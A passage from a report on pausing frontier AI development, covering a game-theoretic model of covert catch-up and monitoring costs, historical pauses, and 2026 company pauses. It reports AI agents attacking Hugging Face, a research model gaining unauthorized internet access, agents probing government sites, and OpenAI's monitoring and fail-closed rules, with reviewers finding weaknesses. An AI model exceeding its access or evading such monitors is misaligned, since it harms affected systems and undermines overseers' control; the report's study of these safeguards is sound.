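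The leader can't count on those 12 months throughout a pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips while they comply, so that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. The visible gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and research capacity to draw on. In the full model, it catches up in 8.6 months if it starts one year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it starts two years in. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

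The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Saved checkpoints keep the restart time short, although the leader would first have to agree that the evidence was good enough.

Gan also tests national rules like those in the previous section against a follower that keeps racing. A monthly cap on risk and a rule that research must use older models reduce the leader's risk. But they raise the total probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97% and 87% respectively, because they slow the leader most near the end, when the follower has a very capable but less safe model and can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the total probability to 41%. These figures assume that the danger ends for both countries when the first one finishes. If it doesn't, the probability is 86% even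 with the minimum shares.

### What deterrence costs

A country will keep to a pause if it expects cheating to leave it worse off, and will agree to monitoring only if it gains more from the pause than it loses from being monitored. Gan gives each country the following payoffs, on an arbitrary scale.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Advance secretly, with no response | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
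| Both race | 1.0 |
| Wait while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the other country discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts, and both are back in a race worth 1.0. If the probability of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. Once *q* reaches 0.32, cheating is no better than the 2.5 from pausing, so inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of discovering the advance in time.

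They must succeed within the response window. If monitoring produces on average *m* discoveries a month, the probability of at least one within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), and reaching 0.32 requires

*m* = 0.383/*w*

Half the window therefore needs twice the monitoring. Each country pays 27*m* for it, and each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. Cooperation is possible only while the cost is no more than the gain:

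27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5

This holds as long as *w* is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

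Halving the cost keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 the follower could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so cooperation does not fail at that point. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

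Closer rivals need less time to catch up. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it. Deterring that follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive at the original cost but affordable at half that cost.

Deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than reliably detecting it. In the model, with just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Catching 90% of breaches at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains. The model therefore offers little assurance against a government that misjudges its chances or cares more about winning than the payoffs reflect.

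The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in the table, where racing is better than waiting. In the AI Futures Project's example, however, the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and the model raises it to 80% in a race between two countries. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough that the leader would join a race, which makes the threat believable. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

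### What the model assumes

None of the inputs that set these dates was measured. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and fitting the model to those two figures gives the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which is 81% at first. Gan assumes the growth in computing and chooses the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control on which the payoffs are based.

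The dates depend on some of these choices. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. The model separately assumes a 12-month window for catching a cheating leader, and if that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the date may fall to month 12.4. The model also counts being overtaken as a serious loss, even though the leader would still reach the most advanced level first once it restarted. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome even with ideal monitoring, so the model shows when a pause could hold, not that governments would choose one.

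Whatever the exact figures, a pause becomes harder to enforce if computing grows and monitoring doesn't improve. Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than 18.9 months, but its joint control of chip factories could help the two countries stop adding chips, which would keep the catch-up time in the model at 12 months. They would then give up the growth in AI services that is supposed to make the plan attractive, and better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

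In Gan's model, the follower also breaks out with its whole programme, which would be hard to conceal if data centres were audited. A hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would have about 12% of the research speed, because research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power. In the simple formula, that lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 26. The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to reach a decisive military advantage, which is a more distant goal than catching up. The formula is probably too pessimistic, since it allows a tiny project to absorb the leader's ideas as fast as a national one. But the AI Futures Project is also unsure of its own figure, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and differing intuitions within the team.

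### What inspection gives away

An inspector who can confirm that a country has stopped may also learn how its models work, what its military uses them for and where its data centres are vulnerable. Companies similarly worry that evaluators might take secrets to a competitor. These risks can make monitoring unacceptable even if the equipment is cheap. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from leaks. In his example, doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to rule out an agreement, so leaks could matter more than the price of the hardware.

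Designers of verification systems try to make them reveal only what the agreement requires. Network limits, for example, don't expose the code, and the secure computer that repeats sampled work can report only whether a sample matched. Inspectors would have to trust that computer to give the right answer, and the operator would have to trust it not to leak information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes having several different machines repeat the same work.

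Plan A instead makes most research transparent to both sides. This makes cheating easier to notice, but it also gives the follower the leader's methods, which a country that broke the agreement could use in a hidden project.

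## Pauses that have been tried

No group of AI developers has yet paused their work together under inspection. Governments and scientists have jointly paused other dangerous work, usually with few or no checks. Their experience is relevant to what an AI agreement would have to settle: who pauses, exactly which work stops and which continues, who stays outside the agreement, and what ends the pause.

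### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March, just after finishing a series, and started again in September because the other two had carried on. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Americans and the British stopped on time. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, and then stopped too. Eisenhower said these tests had released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it. If the offer had lapsed automatically at the first breach, the pause would have ended in its first week.

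The moratorium stopped only nuclear explosions. All three countries went on designing and building weapons, and American scientists ran experiments that came close to counting as nuclear tests. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes 35 of these at Los Alamos during the moratorium. None released more nuclear energy than the equivalent of half a pound of explosive, and the government didn't count them as nuclear tests. AI developers could similarly disagree about how large an experiment has to be before it counts as a training run.

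France, which had made no commitment, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already weakened their commitments to the pause. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and the Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. After that the pause had no end date and lasted only as long as each side preferred it to a new round of tests.

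The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the French tests among its reasons, and exploded a weapon two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun during the moratorium. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test. President Kennedy said that spring that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. An AI developer with a saved checkpoint could restart much faster, but it would still be behind a rival that had secretly kept working.

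In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, notes that the treaty still allowed underground tests, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance. According to the column, a speed limit on AI probably couldn't work the same way, because a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the building could do better, but the earlier moratorium on nuclear tests never had any. Experts proposed about 180 monitoring posts in 1958, but the three governments never agreed to build them.

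### Two pauses among biologists

In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists asked for this pause although nobody had been hurt. Most other work could continue, but the letter urged caution about inserting animal genes.

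The deferral was supposed to last until scientists understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them, which could have taken decades. But the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a date for reconsidering the deferral. About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to let most experiments go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Some laboratories still had to wait, because the riskier permitted experiments required weakened bacteria that nobody had yet bred. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

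Berg later recalled that, as far as he knew, scientists everywhere had respected the pause. He was in a position to know about open research, but no one inspected laboratories. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar at about the time its government was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Nothing shows that Soviet laboratories did the deferred experiments in those seven months, but outsiders couldn't have found out if they had.

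On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They included the leaders of two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, that had altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air. Governments were arguing at the time about whether journals should publish the two teams' results. Vaccine research and the monitoring of natural strains continued during the pause, which bound only the signatories and the laboratories they ran.

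Sixty days was far too short for governments to decide on safety rules, so the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date. They ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, but told colleagues to restart only in countries that had settled their rules. Laboratories in the United States, and foreign ones with American funding, therefore had to wait longer. The restart was less coordinated than the start of the pause had been, because a slow government delayed only the work it funded or regulated.

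Biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. Few laboratories could do the work, and secret results were worth little to their scientists, who wanted to publish. Funders and journals could punish anyone who ignored the pause. An AI company can earn money from a model without explaining how it built the model, and its investors may reward it for continuing during a pause.

### The 2023 letter

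On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

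No laboratory stopped. In May, Google announced that it was already training its next model, Gemini, and in July Musk introduced a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the developers didn't act quickly. But it named no coordinator to collect the developers' answers. Outsiders also couldn't have checked whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, the letter's limit, because OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much computing had gone into it. A developer that wanted to comply would have had to stop first and hope that the others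 followed.

### The statements of 2026

The 2026 calls for a slowdown came from inside the companies. The employees who signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, could pressure their employers, but most had no authority to stop a training run.

Company heads do have that authority. When Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, Altman replied that he agreed and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Alberto reports. None of these statements committed a company to stop anything by a certain date, and Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay was published.

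The four men had still said publicly that they thought progress was too fast. Before that, each company might have had to guess whether its main American rivals agreed. A government could have used this to propose a date. President Trump instead called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, The New Indian Express reports, and later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He did agree with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed the hotline that the two countries set up for reporting incidents. Either country could use the hotline to report a failed safety test, but neither has to pause in response to a report.

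On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't access technical systems in unintended ways;
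2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies will also meet to set standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and doesn't establish who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

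None of the four commitments requires a pause. The board committee is the closest to an overseer because directors can order managers to stop, but each committee would decide only for its own company. No Chinese developer signed the accord. OpenAI had stopped training its strongest models when Brockman signed, but the accord included no request for the other companies to do the same.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts would help with the 2023 scheme in which one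 developer's failed test pauses the others, but the signers would also need to agree what to do after receiving one.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's first halt came in July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in research for any job that could run code or reach the internet. It then examined the jobs one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but continued other research. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

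A second trigger overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety work. OpenAI had at least set this trigger in advance, and it didn't require proof of danger, but it applied only to OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

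OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify the delay. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. The monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This fail-closed rule applies to a single job, and it is much more precise than any rule a company has published for stopping all its training.

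In September OpenAI paused work again after a research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. OpenAI later listed internal use of frontier models among the activities that resumed, so that had also stopped, at least in part. Most proposals for a pause don't cover internal use.

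OpenAI said it would restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It also expected to have to pause again as new problems appeared. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found, and barred frontier training from the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

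Outsiders could not have followed this pause closely enough to match it. Counting back eleven days from 1 October gives a start date of 20 September, but the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. A rival that paused when the news broke that weekend and waited for the announcement to resume would have paused for about four weeks, most of them after OpenAI had already resumed.

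METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the summer, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. So OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough, and whether it had met that standard.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the September decision a good one in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She was less comfortable with companies making such decisions themselves, because there is no settled science of how to develop these systems safely and a company with a close competitor may judge the risk differently from the public.

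### Anthropic holds back a run

Anthropic also suspended some of its hacking tests and some high-risk training environments that August, after its models had taken unauthorised actions, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Azerbaijani agency Report. Most of the training later resumed with closer monitoring and better isolation. Two leading developers had paused similar work for similar reasons within weeks of each other, but each had set its own terms.

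The November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic called it a precaution, and Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that no specific security breach triggered it. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve alignment and better protect its weights against theft. Smaller research projects continued.

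Anthropic decides when it has made enough progress to start training. It has published no test for this, but it has described some of the work. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. These figures show effort, but not how much work remains.

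A six-week pause may be a real sacrifice. A rival three months behind could close half the gap if the pause delays Anthropic's next release by the full six weeks. The delay may be shorter, because staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models and use the improvements in January.

The newsletter Tech Trenches is unimpressed, pointing out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. Five weeks later, the company presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so it was earning money from new models while it held back a future one. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, though purchases by index funds may explain some of the rise.

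The prospectus also supports Anthropic's case. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did move something, as the newsletter concedes. Anthropic seems to have given up more when it restricted Mythos earlier, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

Amodei hopes that restraint of this kind will spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws its rivals into that race, and that it could set a good example from second place. Recruitment may well spread a practice such as publishing safety reports,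 but it is a slow way to stop training runs, since a rival might pause long after the first company had resumed.

### What made a pause joint

No AI pause so far has had a trigger or end condition shared by several developers, or a way for each to confirm that the others had stopped.

| Pause | Trigger | End condition | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Shared: the opening of talks | One year at first, then none | Distant detection, no inspectors |
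| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Shared: a public letter | Better knowledge or containment, with a meeting to decide | None |
| H5N1, 2012 | Shared: an agreed date | 60 days at first, then national rules | None specific to the pause |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI's own incident | OpenAI's judgement, job by job | A pilot review of its monitoring |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI's own incident | OpenAI's judgement | Repairs not verified by outsiders |
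| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's judgement | Possible through embedded evaluators |

The three older pauses each began with a date or a document that every participant could see, and the participants decided later how to end them. AI developers had a similar opportunity in late September. OpenAI had already stopped, the heads of its main American rivals had publicly supported a slower pace, and most of those heads were in one room on the 29th. They could have agreed to pause their largest runs until, say, 15 October and let METR look at them. But consumers had sued four of the companies eleven days earlier over an alleged agreement to slow down, and the president who had invited the executives opposed such an agreement.
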